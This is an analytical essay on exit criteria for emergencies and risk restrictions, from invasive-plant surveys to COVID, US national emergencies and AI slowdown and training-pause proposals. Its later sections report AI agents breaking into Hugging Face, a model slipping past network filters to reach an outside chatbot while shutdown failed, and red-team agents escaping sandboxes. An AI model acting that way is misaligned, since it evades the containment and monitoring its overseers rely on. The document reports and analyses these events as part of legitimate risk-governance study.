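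According to the review *Declaring eradication of invasive species* (2009), managers who stop surveying for an invasive plant too early risk letting it spread undetected and do great damage, while those who stop too late waste money looking for a plant that is already gone.

A simplified version of the rule needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that the plant is still there.
- d, the chance that a survey finds it if it is.
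- L, the damage it would do if managers stopped looking and it spread.
- C, the cost of a survey.

If finding the plant lets managers remove it in time, another survey prevents expected damage of p × d × L, where p is the probability that the plant is still there, d is the probability that a survey detects it if it is, and L is the damage it would otherwise cause. Managers should keep surveying while this is more than C, the cost of a survey. Each survey that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the plant is still there by 1 − d.

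Suppose managers start with even odds, each survey costs $10,000 and has a 60 percent chance of finding the plant, and the damage would be $1 million.

| Empty surveys so far | Chance the plant remains | Expected damage the next survey would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $300,000 |
| 1 | 29% | $171,000 |
| 2 | 14% | $83,000 |
| 3 | 6.0% | $36,000 |
| 4 | 2.5% | $15,000 |
| 5 | 1.0% | $6,000 |

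Managers should stop after five surveys that find nothing, when the next one would cost more than it is worth. If each survey had only a 20 percent chance of finding the plant, they should stop after 14, with a 4.2 percent chance that the plant remains. They would accept a higher risk because each survey would reduce it less. The right confidence level therefore depends on the case.

If the damage were $10 million, two more surveys would be enough. Very high stakes do not require an endless search if the surveys are good at detecting their target. Even damage a trillion times greater than in the original example would justify only 30 more surveys, because each one that finds nothing cuts the odds by 60 percent.

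When to declare an invasive plant eradicated depends heavily on estimates of how well surveys detect it and how long it persists. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that these estimates are often hard to obtain, and instead calculates the chance that a plant remains from the pattern of past sightings. For the weed *Helenium amarum*, the recommended time to stop under Regan and colleagues' method was after three years of surveys that found no plants, compared with 11 years under methods based on sightings.

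### Ending an emergency while the danger continues

By May 2023, COVID-19 was not expected to disappear, but WHO had to decide whether it was still a "public health emergency of international concern", a legal status it had held since January 2020. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, it must threaten other countries through international spread, and it must be one that may require a coordinated international response.

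When WHO's emergency committee met on 4 May, members cited falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity from infection and vaccination (WHO, 2023). They agreed that the virus would keep spreading and evolving but was no longer unusual or unexpected. The Director-General accepted their advice to end the emergency, although WHO still assessed the global risk as high.

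He said that COVID-19 had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, counting only known deaths, according to *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* by Gavi, an international vaccine organisation. At that rate, it would kill about 175,000 people a year. The decision was thus a judgement that ordinary health services should now manage the disease, not the result of deaths falling below a threshold. Gavi adds that the committee had kept the emergency in place at its previous meeting to maintain global attention, so the status was partly a tool for getting governments to act.

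The Director-General told the committee that countries were reporting much less surveillance data to WHO, which could have made the decline in recorded deaths look steeper than it was. But immunity and better treatment were independent reasons to expect a real decline.

WHO also made the decision easy to reverse if a dangerous new variant appeared. At WHO's press conference the next day, the Director-General warned countries not to dismantle the systems they had built and said he would convene another committee if necessary. Vaccines that WHO had authorised for emergency use kept their authorisation.

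### Emergencies that nobody ends

Emergency powers often last longer than the crisis that justified them. In 1973, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. As Little recounts for History.com, one dated from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires the president to renew each new emergency every year or let it lapse.

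The first emergency under the Act is still in force. President Carter declared it in November 1979, after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, so the crisis is no longer a reason for sanctions on Iran, though there may be other good reasons today. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* still lists a renewal in November 2025. Federation of American Scientists (2019) describes a court case in which the government used powers based on this emergency against an Australian exporter almost 40 years after the embassy seizure.

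The first 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list were declared between 1979 and September 2001, and presidents renewed nine of them in 2025 or 2026. Some of the others ended only in name. Six of the 33 have the same title, "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the latest is still in force. A 1980 emergency concerned transactions with Iran. President Carter revoked its restrictions in 1981 but left the emergency in place, and it seems that nobody has renewed or ended it since.

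Most of these emergencies rely on a law that lets presidents control economic transactions. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) counted 69 emergencies under that law by January 2024, 39 of them ongoing. By September 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 77, with 46 ongoing. These totals imply that presidents declared eight new emergencies in about 20 months, while only one ended.

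Some emergencies last because the danger remains, such as the US emergency over the spread of weapons of mass destruction, declared in 1994. But the rate of renewal is a poor guide to which dangers persist, because the president who holds the emergency powers also decides whether to keep them, and can renew an emergency with only a short notice. WHO's smallpox staff, by contrast, were not allowed to certify their own success.

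The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that new emergency declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress also vote on each yearly renewal. This would give the decision to people who do not hold the emergency powers. But a deadlocked Congress could let a justified emergency declaration lapse, so the right default depends on whether ending an emergency too early would be worse than ending it too late.

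### What is missing for an unprecedented catastrophe

Four conditions helped the disease declarations work, and a catastrophe that has never happened meets only some of them.

| Condition | Infectious disease | A catastrophe that has never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Countable events | Health workers can find and test individual cases | Missing: the first case would be the catastrophe |
| A known maximum delay | Hidden smallpox outbreaks came to light within 34 weeks | Missing: a weapon can stay dangerous for decades without anyone using it |
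| Continued surveillance | Searches continue after the declaration | Possible for dangers that people already know about |
| Cheap reinstatement | Officials can bring back controls when cases return | Possible after a warning, but not after the catastrophe |

The lack of countable events is the most serious gap. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, it would take more than 900 years without a catastrophe to provide as much evidence as one empty plant survey in the example above. Waiting would also not protect anyone, because it could reveal only the catastrophe itself. Near misses are easier to count, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

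Officials cannot say how long a quiet period must last unless they know the maximum delay. The Ebola rule was too short even though doctors had studied many outbreaks and knew the incubation period. No comparable figure exists for a misaligned AI that waits until it can act safely, or for a stockpile of engineered pathogens.

Surveillance and reinstatement are more promising because governments can prepare for them in advance. Inspectors could keep watching laboratories, arsenals and AI developers after a declaration, and governments could keep trained staff and legal powers ready to restore controls. Ebola returned to Liberia after both of WHO's 2015 declarations that the outbreak was over, and it was still contained each time. With an existential danger, governments would have to act on a warning sign, because if they waited for proof that the danger had returned, they would have no chance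 to correct their mistake.

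## What should count as the end of the risk period?

Health officials knew what had to disappear before they could declare smallpox over. Existential risk has no such agreed endpoint, so people could agree on the entire hazard curve and still disagree by more than a century about when the risk period ends.

### Four criteria on one curve

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year now and halves every ten years. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the catastrophe has a 13 percent chance of ever happening. The table applies four possible criteria to this curve.

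| Criterion for the end | Years from now | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of catastrophe in all later time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the total hazard is past | 10 | 0.5% a year | 7.0% |
| The rate falls below 0.1% a year | 33 | 0.1% a year | 1.4% |
| The remaining risk falls below 1% | 38 | 0.07% a year | 1.0% |
| The rate falls below 1 in 870,000 a year | 131 | 0.0001% a year | 0.002% |

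The halfway point is useful for planning. A protective technology that takes ten years to build, for example, would arrive too late for half of the danger. But the halfway point doesn't measure how large the danger is. If the hazard had started a thousand times lower, the halfway point would still come at ten years. On the original curve, the rate at that point is almost three times the average that Ord's estimate implies for this century.

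A limit on the yearly rate suits decisions that people review every year, because they can compare the danger with the cost of another year's protection. It is easier to apply because it requires no forecast, but it doesn't account for risk in later years. If the rate fell to 0.1 percent and stayed there, the chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years would be 63 percent.

The remaining risk comes closest to what Ord means by existential security, but it depends on a forecast. If the hazard halved every 20 years instead of every ten, the rate would fall below 0.1 percent after 66 years and the remaining risk would fall below 1 percent after 97. If a constant extra hazard of 0.01 percent a year were added to the original curve, the rate would still fall below 0.1 percent after about 35 years, but the remaining risk would never fall below 1 percent. Officials could make the forecast easier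 by counting only the risk over the next century. On the original curve, this hardly changes the date when the risk falls below 1 percent, because 99.9 percent of the hazard remaining at any moment falls within the following 100 years.

The strictest criterion uses Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural extinction risk. It would show that all dangers together, including those humanity has created, were no greater than the limit on what nature alone posed before. Establishing such a low rate would be extremely difficult. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Their test case is the set of risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The full hazard rate is

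P(sound) × (rate if sound) + P(flawed) × (rate if flawed).

Suppose a careful argument implies a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is then about 1 in 90,000, almost ten times higher than the argument implies. Even if the argument implied a rate of zero, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 870 for the overall rate to meet the criterion. A limit of 0.1 percent a year is much less sensitive to such flaws.

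The remaining risk over a stated period is the best of the four tests of whether the risk period is over. It is a poor guide to when a government should lift a particular restriction, because it doesn't account for the restriction's benefits or drawbacks.

### A rule for lifting restrictions

Write c for what a restriction costs per year, L for the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and Δh for the hazard rate that lifting the restriction would add. Keeping the restriction for another short time dt costs c × dt. Lifting it for that time would add an expected loss of Δh × L × dt. A government should therefore keep the restriction while

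Δh × L > c.

If the restriction removes a share s of the hazard rate h that the world would face without any restrictions, Δh is s × h. The time to lift it is when h falls to c/(sL).

The costs and effects in the next table are invented for illustration. The table assumes that the curve above describes the hazard without restrictions, that each restriction works independently of the others, and that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of world output.

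| Restriction | Yearly cost, as a share of world output | Share of the hazard it removes | Lift it when the unrestricted rate is | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest AI training runs | 3% | 50% | 0.06% | 41 |
| Inspection of data centres | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005% | 76 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Duty to report near misses | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002% | 123 |

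If one event removed all the danger, a government could lift all four restrictions on the same day. If the danger declines gradually, the government should lift them over 82 years, starting with the one that imposes the largest burden relative to the protection it gives.

The order in which restrictions are lifted doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. Doubling L adds ten years to every date, and multiplying it by a million adds about 200 years, but the training ban is still lifted first. People who disagree about the value of future generations could therefore agree on the order, though not on the dates. If the hazard stopped falling at some level above zero, a large enough L would justify keeping every restriction permanently.

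If the ban delayed more and more useful technology, so that its cost doubled every ten years, the government should lift it after about 20 years instead of 41.

The calculation is harder when restrictions overlap. Suppose two independent safeguards each stop 90 percent of attempts to cause a catastrophe, so that 1 percent get past both. Removing one safeguard lets through another 9 percent of attempts, and then removing the other lets through another 90 percent. Each safeguard looks fairly unimportant while the other is in place, so officials should recalculate Δh after every step.

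### Margins for error

Lifting a restriction too early is usually worse than lifting it too late. If the hazard halves every ten years, lifting the restriction ten years early causes a net expected loss of 4.4 times its yearly cost, while lifting it ten years late causes a loss of 2.8 times that cost. For an error of 30 years, the losses are 71 and 17 times the yearly cost. The early loss is larger because the added hazard doubles with every ten years that the decision comes too soon, while a late decision can never waste more than the restriction's full cost each year.

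This justifies a safety margin, which should grow with the uncertainty. If the true Δh might be three times the estimate, officials could wait until the estimate has fallen to a third of the break-even level, which would take another 16 years.

Officials also need protection against a false recovery, in which the measured danger falls for a while but the real danger doesn't. They could require several good years in a row. If an indicator has a 10 percent chance each year of looking good by accident, and the errors are independent, the chance of three such years in a row is 0.1 percent. But if the same error recurs every year, perhaps because a laboratory has learned to hide its failures, the chance stays at 10 percent. Officials could also set the level of measured danger for lifting a restriction well below the level for reimposing it, so that small changes don't make them switch back and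 forth.

Officials need a smaller margin to lift a restriction if they can reimpose it. Suppose a restriction costs 1 percent of world output a year. Lifting it has a 90 percent chance of causing an expected loss of 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance of causing an expected loss of 10 percent a year. The average loss is 1.09 percent a year, more than the restriction costs, so lifting it permanently would be a mistake. If officials could lift it for a five-year trial, find out in that time which case was true, and reimpose it if necessary, the trial would have an expected net cost of 0.45 percent of a year's output. Afterwards the expected gain would be 0.81 percent a year, which would repay that cost in about seven months.

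Not every decision allows a trial. If a government lets researchers publish the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, it cannot make the recipe secret again. A trial also works only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe.

### When protection keeps the risk low

A low hazard rate may mean that the danger has faded or that people are holding it down. In the illustration, the four restrictions together remove 85 percent of the hazard. The actual rate rises from about 0.009 percent a year just before the government lifts the training ban to about 0.039 percent just afterwards. Lifting the ban was still the right decision on the assumptions given, but people who watched only the actual rate would see the danger more than quadruple in a day.

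The mistake could be much larger. Suppose the hazard without protection stays at 1 percent a year forever and protection removes 99 percent of it. The actual rate is then 0.01 percent a year, which easily meets the 0.1 percent criterion. If a government concluded that the danger was over and dismantled the protection, the risk would return to 1 percent a year.

Permanent protection must survive wars, budget cuts and changes of government. If it lapsed for five years in every century, the average hazard rate would be about 0.06 percent a year, and the lapses would account for more than four-fifths of it. Preventing lapses would therefore reduce the risk far more than strengthening the protection.

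Officials therefore have to estimate what would happen without the protection, which nobody can observe while it is in place. They could relax a rule in one place first, or run tests with safeguards switched off, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Both methods work better for safeguards that face frequent small attacks than for those meant to stop one enormous disaster.

### Exit conditions in AI proposals

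The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the treaty behind the delay as essentially an arms control deal that lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, people would use that time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible.

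The scenario gives a date for ending the slowdown, but the reason to end it is that people have finished this work. A government that adopted the plan would have to decide what to do if alignment was still unsolved in 2040, and whether to end the slowdown early if researchers seemed to have solved it by 2035.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would check on each other through auditors working in data centres and chip factories. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China would have similar assurance about American chips. These audits could show whether each country was keeping the agreement, but not whether alignment was solved.

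The audits might also become less protective over time. Suppose 1.5 percent of a country's chips are hidden, and better software doubles what each chip can do every year. After six years, the hidden chips could do as much work as 96 percent of the country's chips could do at the start. A fixed limit on hidden chips would therefore allow increasingly dangerous work, even if violations of the agreement didn't increase.

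*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a stricter halt. It would postpone superintelligence until people have developed and put in place proper protections, which could take decades. The proposal includes draft treaty text and stages leading up to the full agreement. The halt would end once superintelligence "can be developed safely".

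If "safely" meant without any risk, the halt would never end. If each government could interpret the word for itself, the halt might end as soon as one became impatient. The members could write a number into the treaty, like the ceiling in Gan's model, but they would still have to agree on an estimate of the risk. The voting rule might matter as much as the number. One cautious state could prolong the halt indefinitely if ending it required unanimity, and if any state could leave, the least cautious one would decide when the halt ended for everybody.

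The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes conditions for starting an AI slowdown. It warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, so it would support a slowdown only if automated AI research introduced serious risks. Experts would specify in advance which automated research activities are dangerous and set thresholds for them based on careful analysis. If a company exceeded a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources away from those activities.

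This avoids a slowdown before there is a reason for one. But the same threshold cannot easily determine when the slowdown ends, because companies rarely lose a capability once they have it. A company that has automated its research will probably still be above the threshold a year later. Someone would have to decide that its safeguards had improved enough for it to move the resources back, which requires a second threshold for safety.

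In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, he outlined legislation that, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. The restriction on a company would end once its safeguards had improved enough, even if AI had not become less capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that the essay proposes no specific values.

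| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who would judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Solved alignment and widely shared power, by 2040 in the scenario | Presumably the US and Chinese governments | Audits of chips cannot show that alignment is solved |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | Superintelligence can be developed safely | Presumably the member states | They would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable |
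| IFP's if-then thresholds | Presumably, adequate safeguards for the activity that crossed the threshold | Presumably whoever applies the thresholds | Falling back below a capability threshold is unlikely |
| Amodei's proposed law | Safety improvements that match the new capabilities | A qualified agency | Capability and safety have no common scale |

All four would need a measure of how much danger a safeguard removes. Without one, a judge can check whether a company has completed a list of tasks, but not whether those tasks were sufficient.

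### How companies ended their 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to set exit conditions for real pauses in 2026. These were pauses in training at individual companies, and neither company claimed that a successful restart would end the risk period.

In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had committed to slowing or stopping work on any system it could not safeguard well enough, and after the break-in it paused for the first time. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

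Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted work gradually, first restoring a more limited way for models to run code, then assessing each paused workload before allowing it to resume. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. Many workloads involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had upgraded the environments they ran in. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

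This resembles the rule for lifting restrictions in stages. The activities with the greatest benefit for safety resumed first, and the most dangerous had to wait. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. It said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

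A second pause began after an incident on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the network filters and used it to query an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the expected automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

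OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. By then it had added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the connection. It had also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It reported that the tests revealed no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

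That is a fairly weak assurance, because routes that are difficult to exploit may still exist. Fixing every known flaw also doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. Comparing independent searches can give an estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws (five out of 20), so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all flaws, which puts the total at about 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true number is probably higher.

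OpenAI itself judged that the protections were sufficient. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had examined its monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* dates their work to between 21 July and 11 August, well before the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

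On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident triggered the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January.

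Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports an earlier disclosure that Anthropic had put off the initial training of a new model for more than a month to improve its security. It is unclear whether this was part of the same delay.

| Pause | Stated condition for resuming | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks for most of the affected training | Review of the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July |
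| OpenAI, largest training run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards from smaller runs | Until 28 August | No published outside approval |
| OpenAI, after the September incident | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | 11 days, to 1 October | Earlier review only, with fixes unverified |
| Anthropic, next model | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No published outside test of the condition |

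OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold until the company had gathered more evidence, so inconclusive evidence would have prolonged the pause. Anthropic's training will begin in January unless the company decides to extend the delay, so its pause will end by default even if the evidence is inconclusive.

Anthropic is under more outside scrutiny than its condition suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But that estimate concerns the speed of development and doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough for the company to resume.

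The company has also introduced a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the wait is 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Diario TI reports that he describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it ends on schedule regardless of what researchers have learned, unless someone has the authority to extend it. Amodei's proposed law would give an agency that authority.

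How much confidence these exits deserve depends on whether careful work can make much more capable AI systems safe. Amodei thinks that building AI carefully can make the risk very small, though never zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but rejects the assumption that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. By the end of November, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal systems. This is substantial progress towards a safe restart if Amodei is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, it may be necessary work that leaves the most serious danger almost unchanged.

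Companies also have an incentive to resume too soon. Anthropic warned investors that training delays could postpone revenue and put it behind competitors. A company bears much of the cost of its own pause, but a catastrophe would harm everyone. On the illustrative curve, a company that bore the full cost of a restriction but counted only a thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe would lift the restriction 100 years earlier than a government that counted the whole loss. Such a company would never adopt the training ban.

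### Who may define and judge the danger?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more broadly to leaving such decisions to a small group. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on ambiguous definitions and on a moral outlook that most people don't share. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which future would be best. They also call for a more diverse field and for democratic control over its policy recommendations, partly because fear of catastrophe can be used to justify dangerous emergency measures.

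Whether the risk period has ended can depend on how catastrophe is defined. If a permanent world dictatorship prevented every war, someone who counts only extinction might say the danger was over, while Ord would say the catastrophe had already happened.

Democratic control over the rule for lifting restrictions matters most in deciding how bad a catastrophe would be and how much freedom or wealth people should give up to avoid it. These are questions of value, on which experts have no special authority. How much hazard a restriction removes is a factual question, and a majority vote would not make the answer more accurate.

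The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice because someone has to choose the experts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. A sixfold change in a government's estimate of the hazard would move every date on the illustrative curve by 26 years, so a government could influence the outcome just by choosing whom to ask. It could limit this problem by publishing estimates from several groups, with the date each implies, and letting a legislature decide between them.

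### Should anyone declare an end?

Declaring the risk period over could help people recover powers they gave up during the danger. Emergency powers often outlast their purpose, as American presidents' renewals of them show. Governments could use the claim that "the risk period is not over" to justify surveillance or restrictions on research for centuries. A public criterion would give citizens a standard to hold their government to.

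Ord gives another reason to care about the end of the risk period. He proposes that once humanity has reached existential security, it should begin a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before anyone makes irreversible choices. Declaring the risk period over might seem a natural point to begin this reflection.

However, people can begin thinking about the future at any time. The long reflection needs safety mainly because it could take centuries, so a low yearly hazard rate is not enough. A 200-year reflection that starts when the remaining risk for all time is 1 percent has at least a 99 percent chance of finishing. If it starts when the hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent a year, and the rate stays there, there is an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe before it finishes.

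The main argument against a declaration is that it might make people careless. Suppose a government declares the risk period over in year 33 of the illustrative curve, when the hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent. If the rate keeps halving every ten years, the remaining risk is 1.4 percent. If the declaration causes funding and attention to fall so much that the rate halves only every 50 years, the remaining risk is 7 percent, five times as high, even though the government reported the hazard rate correctly.

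Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. But governments can avoid most of it, because they can end a particular emergency power without announcing that the danger has passed. Each restriction could have its own expiry date, and people who don't hold the emergency power could decide whether to renew it. Less burdensome measures, such as monitoring and near-miss reporting, could continue long after a government lifted the more burdensome ones. If it still wanted to declare the risk period over, it could publish its estimate of the remaining risk over a stated period, the protections that estimate depends on, and the warning signs that would make it withdraw the declaration.
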